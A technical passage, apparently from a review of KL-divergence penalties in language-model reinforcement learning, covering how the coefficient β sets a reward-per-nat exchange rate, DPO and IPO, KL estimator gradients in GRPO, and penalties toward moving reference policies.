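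An opponent is also easy to find for almost any penalty. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the result to convex penalties in general, and Ortega and Lee apply it to the risk penalty that investors use in portfolio theory. The opponent isn't unique, either. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts from a set of errors and derives the penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the set it uses to derive the KL penalty is smaller than theirs and has a different shape. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that an entropy bonus can solve any robust-reward problem when paired with a suitable reward, but constructing that reward requires solving the problem first. An opponent's existence is therefore little evidence that a penalty suits the errors of an actual reward model.

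The two interpretations still lead to different choices of β. If β sets how much reward the policy must gain for each extra unit of information, a more accurate reward model is no reason to lower it. If the penalty is insurance against reward errors, β should fall as the reward model improves and reach zero for a checker that makes no mistakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses this argument to justify dropping the penalty.

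The insurance reading also implies that the reference should be a policy whose responses the reward model scores reliably. This is normally the model that generated the responses for the comparisons, even if an earlier model has more varied output. If developers later collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, they have a reason to change the reference too. The Bayesian reading gives no such reason, because a more accurate reward model doesn't change the prior that the reference represents.

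## What the coefficient sets

Guarding against reward errors and penalizing information call for different values of β. Korbak and colleagues say the coefficient determines how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference. For the ideal policy, β is exactly the rate at which reward trades off against that departure.

### Reward per nat

Instead of setting a penalty, developers can limit the policy's divergence from the reference to Δ nats, averaged over prompts, and maximize reward within that limit. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the solution is again a tilted distribution, with β set so that the divergence equals Δ. This β is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the highest achievable reward rises as Δ increases. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, proves the same equivalence between a limit and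 a penalty for a consumer who can process only so much information, and for whom attention therefore has a price, as goods do. Setting a limit and setting a penalty are two ways of choosing a point on the frontier, the curve that gives the highest average reward possible at each divergence.

The exchange rate follows from two derivatives. Let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the reference policy and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Under the tilted distribution, the log probability of a response is

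log π*(y) = log π0(y) + λr(y) − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward E[r], so each log probability changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. The average reward then changes at the rate

dE[r]/dλ = Σ π*(y) · r(y) · (r(y) − E[r]) = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give this derivation step by step. For the divergence, averaging log π* − log π0 gives KL = λE[r] − log Z, and therefore

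dKL/dλ = E[r] + λ · Var(r) − E[r] = λ · Var(r)

Dividing the first rate by the second leaves 1/λ, which is β. Along the frontier, one more nat buys β units of reward.

In the example of A, B and C, the variance of the reward is 0.66 at β = 0.5. Raising λ from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.066 to the average reward and 0.136 nats to the divergence, or 0.49 units of reward per nat. This rate holds only for small changes, because β falls as λ rises. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 1.10 units of reward and 3.30 nats of divergence, about a third of a unit per nat.

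The variance also explains why this policy changes so much over a narrow range of β. The variance is 0.12 under the reference policy, peaks at 0.68 near β = 0.44, where A and C are equally likely, and drops to 0.07 at β = 0.2, where nearly every response is C.

Under the ideal policy, a small increase in KL divergence would raise expected reward at the same rate on every prompt where responses differ in reward, and the coefficient sets that rate. If the rate were higher on one prompt than on another, shifting some divergence to the first would raise the average reward without changing the total divergence. On prompts where all responses are equally good, diverging gains no reward, so the policy stays at the reference.

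### The square-root relation

The derivatives are easy to integrate if the rewards of the reference's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(λr) and renormalizing it moves the curve up by λσ² without changing its width. The variance is then σ² at every λ, and integrating from λ = 0 gives

gain in average reward = λσ²

KL = λ²σ²/2

Eliminating λ leaves

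gain = σ√(2 · KL)

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times as many nats of divergence. If σ = 1, a divergence of 10 nats gives a gain of 4.5, with β = 0.22. The first nat contributes 1.41 of that gain and the tenth only 0.23.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that no policy can improve on the reference's average reward by more than σ√(2 · KL), provided that the reward's tails under the reference are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This limit holds for any training algorithm, but the gain can exceed it if the reward has fatter tails.

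Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula that doesn't assume any particular distribution:

gain = β · [KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)]

At β = 0.5, the reverse and forward divergences for A, B and C are 0.92 and 0.53 nats. Half their sum is 0.72, which equals the rise in average reward from 0.11 to 0.83. The paper's claim that this result disproves the square-root relation is too strong. For a normal distribution, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2 · KL). For other distributions, the square-root formula can be far from the true gain. In the example, σ is 0.34 under the reference, so it predicts a gain of only 0.47 instead of 0.72.

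### From the frontier to a training run

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar relation. In models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the reward rose almost linearly with √KL during training. Korbak and colleagues listed this among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

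The bell-curve derivation also gives a straight line, but it compares finished policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed each policy through a single run. They used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. If σ = 1, the ideal policy at that coefficient would be 500,000 nats from the reference, far beyond where their runs stopped.

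Tan and Hong provide a link between the two situations. They analyse natural gradient flow, an idealized form of training that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. After time t, the policy is the tilted distribution with

λ = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β

When βt is small, λ is nearly equal to t. The policy then moves along the frontier at a steady pace, and β affects only where it would eventually stop. With β = 0.001, λ is 4.99 at t = 5, so the policy is nearly the same as the one that training at β = 0.2 would end with.

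Actual training runs don't follow the frontier this closely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to give safe responses. Both PPO and GRPO fell well below the frontier at every divergence tested, while best-of-N sampling stayed close to it. An explanation of the straight lines must therefore also work for inefficient training.

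Bai and colleagues suggest one. For a small change to the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, and the divergence in proportion to its square. The same fact underlies *LoGRA* (2026), a training method that halves an update when it needs to cut the predicted divergence to a quarter. To see what it implies for the slope, suppose training multiplies each response's probability by 1 + ε · g(y), where ε is small and g averages zero under the reference. The gain is ε · Cov(r, g), and the divergence is about ε² · Var(g)/2, so

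gain ≈ ρσ√(2 · KL)

where ρ is the correlation between r and g under the reference. On the frontier, ρ is 1. A run that also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward has a smaller ρ, but its line is just as straight. The straight line is therefore no sign of efficient training, although its slope could be.

Neither argument fully explains why the line stays straight for so long. Ten nats is a large change in the probability of a whole response, but over 200 tokens it averages only 0.05 nats per token, which may be why the small-change approximation still holds. The bell-curve argument works at any distance, but only if the curve accurately describes the far tail. At 10 nats, the average response scores 4.5 standard deviations above the reference's average, and the reference produces such responses about four times in a million, too rarely to check by ordinary sampling. Both arguments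 also apply only to the proxy reward, not to the true reward.

### Target success rates

With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is simply the success rate. Let A be the reference's success rate on a problem and μ the ideal policy's. The penalized objective multiplies the odds of success by e^λ, so λ is the difference between the two log odds. Dymetman uses this to convert a target success rate into a coefficient:

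β = 1 / (logit μ − logit A)

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)]. Going from 10% to 90% means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, a factor of 81. The logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so β is about 0.23.

| Reference success rate | β for a 90% target | Divergence at 90%, nats | Success rate at β = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 99% |

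Dymetman argues that the target success rate is easier to interpret than β because it means the same thing for a weak reference and a strong one. Developers could estimate A by running the checker on a batch of the reference's answers and then compute β. But problems in a real training set vary widely in difficulty, so a single β gives each a different target. Setting β separately for each problem would give every problem the same target, but the exchange rate would then differ between problems, and the policy would use more nats of KL divergence than its average success rate requires.

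The formula also shows how weak the penalty is in recent reasoning recipes. Even for a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, a β of 0.06 allows an ideal success rate of 90%. The coefficients in several of the 2025 and 2026 recipes discussed earlier are far smaller. The Skywork and *Kevin* teams tried 0.001, Tang and colleagues used 0.0001, and *DAPO* uses none.

### Units and scale

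β is measured in reward per nat, so its value depends on the units of reward. In the bell-curve case, the ideal divergence is σ²/(2β²), so only the ratio of β to σ matters. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy is 50 nats from the reference if σ = 1 and 450 nats if σ = 3.

Papers also scale rewards differently for tasks graded right or wrong. *DAPO* gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, instead of 1 and 0, which doubles the gap between them. If its objective had a KL penalty with β = 0.23, the optimal success rate on a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time would be 99.9%, compared with 90% for rewards of 1 and 0. The original version of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.1 when only 1% are. Relative to the original rewards, the same penalty is therefore five times weaker on the harder problem.

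The coefficient's meaning can also depend on how the objective is written. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β, so its β values of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to 1 and 9 in the usual objective. Some programs average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, which makes it a thousand times weaker for a 1,000-token response at the same β. A published coefficient is therefore of little use without knowing the reward's spread, any normalization, and whether the penalty is a sum or an average.

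### Fixed coefficients, controllers and budgets

A fixed coefficient β sets how much extra reward justifies each additional unit of KL divergence, so the ideal policy's divergence depends on the reward. A KL budget sets the divergence instead, and the multiplier that takes the place of β depends on the reward. If developers accidentally double every reward, the ideal divergence under a fixed β becomes four times as large when rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy. Under a budget, the ideal policy doesn't change because the multiplier also doubles.

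Adaptive controllers approximate a budget by changing β during training. Ziegler and colleagues' controller responds only to the current gap between the measured divergence and its target. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains an eight-billion-parameter model to reason about images, uses a PID controller, which also responds to the accumulated gap and to how fast the gap is changing. Its target is a token-level divergence of 0.15, with an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20, and β can vary from 0.001 to 100. At a divergence of 0.25, the current-gap term raises β by 3% per step. A target of 0.15 nats per token would amount to 75 nats over a 500-token response.

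Other developers set a budget by hand. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tuned β to reach a divergence at which the model kept its helpfulness reward and roughly the same entropy. Among the divergences that met this condition, the larger ones led to safer behaviour after later fine-tuning.

Some methods limit divergence from the previous policy instead of the reference. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes a form of PPO that adjusts β after each round of updates to keep each round's divergence near a target, and *LoGRA* scales each update to fit a divergence budget. These limits control how fast the policy changes, but not how far it moves in total. Because divergence grows with the square of the change, 100 equal steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction put the policy about 100 nats from where it started, not 1.

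Neither a fixed coefficient nor a target divergence determines the result exactly. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports final rewards and divergences for many coefficients, and the reward didn't rise steadily with the divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training. Stopping a run when it reaches a target divergence could also end it too early. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the divergence in standard training overshot and then came back down as the run converged, so a stopping rule could have ended the run before then.

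Developers can estimate the frontier between reward and divergence in advance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reweight scored samples from the reference policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did, to predict the reward and divergence of the ideal policy at each β. A few thousand samples per prompt were enough in their tests, although small values of β needed more. These predictions show how much divergence, in nats, a given reward requires, but they don't show whether that reward is worth having.

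### Where the readings part

Each reading gives a different reason for choosing a point on the frontier:

| Reading | How to set β | When to change β | Which reference to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to explore | High enough to keep varied responses in the samples | Lower it as learning proceeds | One that already gives many kinds of good response |
| Prior | By the strength of the evidence; 1 if the reward is a log probability | Only when there is new evidence | The model with the most information about good responses |
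| Price on information | By a budget in nats | When the budget changes | The default that keeps the average divergence lowest |
| Insurance | By the expected reward error | When the reward model becomes more or less accurate | The model whose responses the reward model scores reliably |

The resulting coefficients can differ widely. Suppose a reward is meant to be the log probability that people approve of a response, and its values under the reference roughly follow a bell curve with σ = 1. On the Bayesian reading, β should be 1, which gives a gain of 1 at a divergence of 0.5 nats. With a budget of 10 nats, β is 0.22 and the gain is 4.5. If the penalty is meant as insurance, suppose the reward model may overrate by 1 unit a pattern that appears in 2% of the reference's responses. The penalty offsets that error if β is at least 1/log 50, or about 0.26, and at that minimum the gain is 3.9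 at 7.7 nats. The budget and insurance values are close only by coincidence, since a possible error of 3 units would raise the insurance value to 0.77 and leave the budget value at 0.22.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues support scaling β with the expected error. Their formula for the true reward lost by training on a proxy includes the error only as exp(error/β), so an error of a given size matters more when β is smaller.

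Only under the exploration reading is the stage of training itself a reason to change β, which should start high and fall later. A controller with a fixed target tends to do the opposite. It lowers β at the beginning, when the policy is still close to the reference, and raises it once the divergence exceeds the target. Developers who want to encourage early exploration and then remove the restriction would need a target that rises during training.

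The choice of reference also distinguishes the interpretations. Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the insurance argument for staying near such a model.

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that developers often train in several rounds, resetting the reference to each round's starting model. If the reward stays the same and follows a bell curve, four rounds of 5 nats each can take the policy 80 nats from the original reference. Resets are acceptable under the exploration reading because they give the policy room to find new responses. They can also be acceptable under the information-price reading, if behaviour the model has already learned becomes its new default. Under the Bayesian reading, a reset is acceptable only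 when there is new evidence, and under the insurance reading, only after developers have retrained the reward model on the current policy's responses.

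## When training does not solve the written objective

The choice of β and reference policy has its intended effect only if training optimizes the penalized objective, and in practice much training optimizes something else. Some methods learn from a fixed dataset and never measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. Others estimate the divergence accurately but compute the wrong gradient from it. Still others measure the divergence from a reference that changes during training.

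### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains on people's comparisons without fitting a reward model. Tutunov and colleagues set out its derivation, which starts by solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown β log Z cancels. If labelers preferred response y_w to response y_l, the model gives that choice the probability

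P(y_w preferred to y_l) = s(βh), where h = log[π*(y_w)/π0(y_w)] − log[π*(y_l)/π0(y_l)]

and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and minimizes −log s(βh) over the dataset. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier that predicts which of two responses won.

With unlimited comparisons of every pair, training gives the correct result. People prefer C to A 88% of the time, and s(2) is 0.88, so the loss for that pair is lowest at βh = 2. At β = 0.5, this means h = 4, so C's odds against A rise by a factor of e⁴, the same factor as under the tilted distribution.

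In J, β multiplies a divergence averaged over the policy's own responses. DPO generates no responses and computes no divergence, so β only sets the scale of h. Each comparison pushes h up with a strength proportional to β · s(−βh), which fades as h grows. The predicted preference reaches 90% at h = 4.4 if β is 0.5, and at h = 22 if β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows larger changes, as in J, but only between responses that someone has compared.

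### Near-certain preferences

Suppose the dataset contains a single comparison of A and C, which C won, so C's win rate in the data is 100%. The loss −log s(βh) keeps falling as h grows, so it has no minimum at any finite h, and in the limit the policy gives A a probability of zero at every β. More generally, β restrains the policy less as the preferences in the data get closer to certain. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) pointed out this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

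A reward model has a similar problem, because the reward gap that best fits one comparison is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argued that reward models underfit in practice, which leaves the penalized objective with a finite gap. If the gap stops at 2, a policy trained at β = 0.5 multiplies C's odds by e⁴. DPO has no separate second stage, so its h stays finite only because the run ends or the network can't fit every comparison. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data therefore partly control how far the policy moves from the reference, which developers expect β to control.

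Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the classifier's loss with a squared one:

(h − 1/(2β))²

IPO's target for h, the change in C's log-odds against A relative to the reference policy, is finite even when C is certain to be preferred: h = 1/(2β). At β = 0.5, if C wins the only comparison, its odds against A rise from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 33. If C wins a share p of the comparisons, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2β). The tilted distribution gives the same result when the reward is a response's win rate against a random member of the pair. A win rate can't exceed 1, so β always has an effect. The drawback is that IPO treats a 99% preference and a 99.99% preference almost alike, although their Bradley–Terry reward gaps differ by 4.6.

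### Responses outside the data

IPO doesn't solve a second problem, which involves responses that no one compared. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of A and C but none of B. At β = 0.5, DPO's loss is lowest when C is 0.61 times as likely as A. The tilted distribution meets this condition, with 43% for A and 26% for C. A policy that gives B 99% of the time, A 0.62% and C 0.38% also meets it. DPO's loss is the same for both, but J is 0.37 for the tilted distribution and −0.17 for the other policy, which is worse than the untrained reference. The other policy also makes C, the response that labelers preferred, less likely than it was under the reference.

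Penalized reinforcement learning would often generate B and deduct about 1.2 from its reward each time. DPO does not make this correction. Networks generalize between similar responses, so a real run is unlikely to end at such an extreme, but the loss does not prevent it. Tutunov and colleagues mention that DPO can come to favour responses outside the intended distribution and does worse than methods that collect fresh responses during training.

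This especially weakens the reading of the penalty as insurance. The penalty is supposed to guard against errors on responses that the trained policy produces much more often than the reference does, and a fixed dataset may contain none of those responses.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that KL divergence is too weak for this job even when training does measure it. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one part of DPO's loss. Where DPO has β log(π/π0), it has

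β · [π/π0 + log(π/π0)]

The new term corresponds to an additional penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/π0 − 1)² over responses drawn from the reference. The method also caps the difference between the two bracketed terms, so a single comparison can't make it grow without limit.

As responses get rarer under the reference policy, the chi-squared penalty rises much faster than the KL penalty. For a policy that always answers C, the KL penalty is 4.6β and the chi-squared penalty is 49.5β. If the policy instead always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the figures are 13.8β and about 500,000β. If the reward model learns about each response separately, its typical error grows faster than the KL penalty but more slowly than the chi-squared penalty.

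Huang and colleagues used this to bound how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any policy π. With n preference comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(K/n), where K is the average of π/π0 over π's own responses. K is 1.1 for always answering A, 11 for always answering B and 100 for always answering C. Matching a policy close to the reference therefore takes few comparisons, even if the data contain almost no information about C. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

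The protection also prevents much of the possible improvement if C really is the best response. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy under the combined penalty gives A 78% of the time, B 18% and C 3.5%, whereas under the KL penalty alone it gives C 26% of the time.

Most other variants keep DPO's logarithm and change the reference. In the classification by Tutunov and colleagues, R-DPO uses a reference that downweights long responses, and DICE uses the policy from the previous round of training. SimPO's "reference" is mostly a power of the current policy, so the average log probability per token replaces the log ratio. SimPO therefore needs no frozen model, but it also has no fixed policy that β could keep the trained policy close to.

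### Three estimates of the divergence

Reinforcement learning does generate responses from the current policy, so it can estimate the divergence. Programs usually choose among three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. For a sampled response, let u = π0(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence. Its average is correct, but single values vary widely and can be negative. k3 adds the term u − 1, which averages zero as long as the policy can still produce everything the reference can. The average is therefore unchanged, and no value is negative. k2 generally has the wrong average. The ideal policy for A, B and C at β = 0.5 illustrates all this:

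| Response | Probability under π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | −0.75 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.26 | 3.25 | 5.29 | 2.29 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.62 | 2.11 | 0.81 |

k3 looks like the best choice, since it has the right average and half the spread of k1. This is why GRPO uses it. But the smaller spread isn't guaranteed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, tested the estimators on two bell curves, where the sampled curve was five times narrower than the reference. The true divergence was 1.13 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged close to 1.13 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, and its standard deviation ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

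### Accurate values, wrong gradients

The larger problem is that an accurate estimate of the penalty doesn't guarantee a correct gradient, and training uses the gradient. The divergence is an average over responses that the policy generates, so a change to the policy affects it by changing both each response's log ratio and how often each response appears.

If a program puts the estimate in the loss, automatic differentiation works on a batch of responses that already exist, so it captures only the change in the log ratios. If a program subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number, and the reinforcement learning update captures only the change in how often responses appear. Either way, the update multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by some number, and a larger number pushes the response's probability down harder. For freshly sampled responses, the possibilities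 are:

| Estimator and place | Multiplier | What the penalty reduces on average |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π0) | KL(π‖π0) |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | nothing |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π0) | KL(π‖π0) |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − π0/π | KL(π0‖π) |
| k3 in the reward | π0/π − 1 + log(π/π0) | KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) |

k1 in the loss pushes every sampled response down equally hard. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. The reference doesn't even appear in the multiplier. k2 in the loss has the opposite character, a wrong value with a correct gradient, and Liu and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to k1 in the reward.

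Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that k3 in the loss restrains the policy more or less by accident, because the gradient comes entirely from the term u − 1, which is there only to reduce the estimate's variance. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the average estimate unchanged, but doubling it doubles the strength of the penalty, and removing it removes the penalty. They find this kind of loss in GRPO's published pseudocode and in two widely used open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct.

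### The penalty in GRPO

k3 in the loss reduces forward KL, which some papers call reverse. A policy that fully optimized reward minus β times forward KL would not be the tilted distribution. As Tang and Munos note, it would be

π(y) = β · π0(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For A, B and C, the two optimal policies are quite different:

| β | Reverse KL: A, B, C | Forward KL: A, B, C |
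|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74%, 20%, 6% | 45%, 9%, 47% |
| 0.5 | 43%, 32%, 26% | 22%, 4%, 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.4%, 6%, 94% | 9%, 2%, 89% |

Under forward KL, C dominates at much larger values of β, because the multiplier 1 − π0/π never exceeds 1 however common a response becomes. But A's probability is still 9% at β = 0.2, because it falls only in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

With a verifiable reward, the success rate at the forward-KL optimum depends little on the reference's success rate. At β = 0.23, on problems that the reference solves 1%, 10% and 50% of the time, the forward-KL optimum has success rates of 77%, 80% and 90%. The tilted distribution's rates are 45%, 90% and 99%, so forward KL gives a much larger improvement on the hardest problems but a smaller one on the rest.

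*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyses the complete method, including its division of rewards by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO's penalty acts essentially as forward KL, and say it is unclear whether its designers intended this. For right-or-wrong problems and very large groups, their analysis implies a success rate of at least 1/(1 + β²) on any problem the reference can solve at all. With β = 0.04, the default in TRL, that is 99.8%. Replacing the penalty with reverse KL restores the exponential form, but the solution may not be unique. To recover the ordinary tilted distribution, developers must also stop dividing by the standard deviation.

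All four readings lead to the tilted distribution, so none of them describes the forward-KL optimum. This also affects the evidence on exploration, because experiments that compared GRPO's standard loss with and without its KL term mostly tested a forward-KL penalty. The difference between forward and reverse KL matters for runs that move far from the reference, but hardly matters near it, where 1 − π0/π and log(π/π0) are almost equal.

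Programs also compute the loss token by token, which changes the penalty again. An early token affects the divergence of the whole response because it influences the tokens that follow. If an opening leads to text that departs from the reference by 10 nats, a correct gradient counts that departure against the opening, but a token-level loss counts only the opening's own log ratio. Tang and Munos conclude that such losses give a partial gradient at best. With k3, they don't give even a partial gradient of any divergence between whole responses, because forward KL would require responses sampled from the reference and the program samples them from the policy. The optimal policies in the table above are therefore exact only when each response is a single choice.

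### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, at coefficients from 0.05 to 1:

- k1 in the reward trained stably.
- k1 in the loss was often unstable. Where it was stable, the results resembled training without a penalty.
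- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient.
- k3 in the loss trained stably despite its incorrect gradient.

The collapse makes sense if we look at a response that has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability. With k1 in the reward, it gets a bonus of 4.6β, which helps it recover. With k3, the same response gets a deduction of 94.4β, which pushes its probability down further.

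Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and forward KL during training but could not explain the difference with either measure. Smaller coefficients gave better results throughout, and in a separate test on predicting what code does, training without any penalty did best.

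The penalty was more useful when the model that generated the answers lagged behind the model in training. Developers often accept this lag because it lets generation and training run at the same time. With lags of 5 to 20 updates, some runs without a penalty became unstable, while a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 kept training stable, both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

Liu and colleagues got a different ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.5 and measured its average score on mathematics benchmarks:

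| Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 |
| None | 41.4 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 |

Using k1 in the loss made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. k2, which has the correct gradient, scored slightly below k3 but kept the policy closer to the reference, with less variable rewards. At such a large coefficient, a penalty that works as intended mainly prevents learning, so k2's lower score isn't evidence that its gradient is wrong.

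This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Shah and colleagues still found that k1 in the reward did better at coefficients of 0.3 and 1. Another possible reason is that the equivalence between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward treats a whole response as one action. Applying k2 token by token leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones, which k1 in the reward includes. Neither team compared the methods at equal divergence, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a better direction and how much from a different effective strength.

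Some developers have corrected k3 instead of replacing it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, explains that using k3 in the loss pushes too hard on tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference. In the example of a response at a hundredth of its reference probability, k3 pushes the probability up with a strength of 99, while the correct gradient has a strength of 4.6. The report corrects this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the token. When the two policies are equal, this ratio is 1 and doesn't change the estimate, but its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

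*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches a similar result by combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) recommends k2 itself for language models that fill in text by diffusion instead of writing it in order. Training these models requires computing the ratio for a whole response at once, and k3 can become enormous because it contains the exponential of a difference in log probabilities. In the paper's Sudoku experiment, the choice of estimator was crucial for stable learning.

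### Penalties toward a recent policy

Even if the gradient is correct, it still matters which policy the penalty is measured from. The clipping in PPO and GRPO limits departure from the policy that generated the current batch. It doesn't bring a token's probability back to its earlier value, and the next batch starts from the new one. If a token's probability rises by the full 20% (relative) each round, it goes from 1% to 95% in 25 rounds.

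Clipping and KL limits are closely related here. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that a cap on the k3 estimate between the old and new policies is equivalent to a clipping range with particular limits. Mirror descent, an older optimization method, uses a KL penalty toward the previous policy directly. Each of its steps solves the penalized problem with the latest policy π_k as the reference:

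π_(k+1)(y) = π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_k

The idealized updates in the Bayesian reading were steps of this kind. If the reward stays the same, substituting the formula into itself shows why their effects add up:

π_2(y) = π_1(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_1 = π0(y) · exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z_0 · Z_1)

and after n steps

π_n(y) = π0(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β) / (Z_0 · Z_1 · … · Z_(n−1))

The denominator is the same for every response, so it is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the tilted distribution with coefficient β/n. Taking n steps with coefficient β, and resetting the reference to the current policy after each one, therefore gives the same policy as taking one step with coefficient β/n from the original reference.

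A moving reference therefore limits how far the policy moves in each step, but not how far it can drift from the start over many steps. At β = 5, no single step for A, B and C exceeds about 0.014 nats, but after 25 steps the policy is 4.2 nats from the start.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, builds a method called KLPO on this kind of step, for agents whose tasks take minutes and finish at unpredictable times. Each task's data then come from some earlier checkpoint, the sampler. KLPO uses that sampler as the reference and fits the condition that holds at the optimum:

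β log[π(y)/μ(y)] = f(y) − c

Here μ is the sampler, c is a constant, and f is either the reward or the advantage (how much better the result was than expected). KLPO minimizes the squared error in this equation over the sampler's responses. It needs no frozen reference model and no ratios that could become too large. For two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other removes c. The loss is then the squared difference between βh and the reward gap, where h uses the sampler as the reference. IPO's loss has the same form, but its reference is π0 and its reward gap is fixed at ½.

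If the network can't represent the optimal policy, KLPO and maximizing J lead to different policies. Maximizing J finds the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the target, while KLPO minimizes the squared log ratio between the policy and the target, averaged over the sampler's answers. KLPO therefore strongly penalizes a policy for dropping a style of answer that the sampler often produces.

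The coefficient in KLPO sets the penalty's strength at each step, so it has no direct counterpart in J. Sampling from old checkpoints also slows the policy's movement. If every update solved its problem exactly and used a sampler four updates old, 100 updates would move the policy only as far as 20 updates with fresh data.

### Two references at once

Many programs use both kinds of restraint. DeepSeek-V3.2's training, for example, combines clipping relative to the sampling policy with a KL penalty toward a reference. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* writes the combination as a single objective. With κ as the coefficient toward the previous policy and β as the coefficient toward the original reference, each step maximizes

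E[r] − κ · KL(π‖π_k) − β · KL(π‖π0)

Suppose the current policy is the tilted distribution with λ = λ_k, where λ is again the inverse of the coefficient. The same calculus as for J shows that the next policy is also a tilted distribution, with

λ_(k+1) = (κ · λ_k + 1) / (κ + β)

λ converges to 1/β for any value of κ, and each step multiplies the remaining gap by κ/(κ + β). The moving reference therefore affects how quickly the policy converges, but not its endpoint, which depends on the fixed reference.

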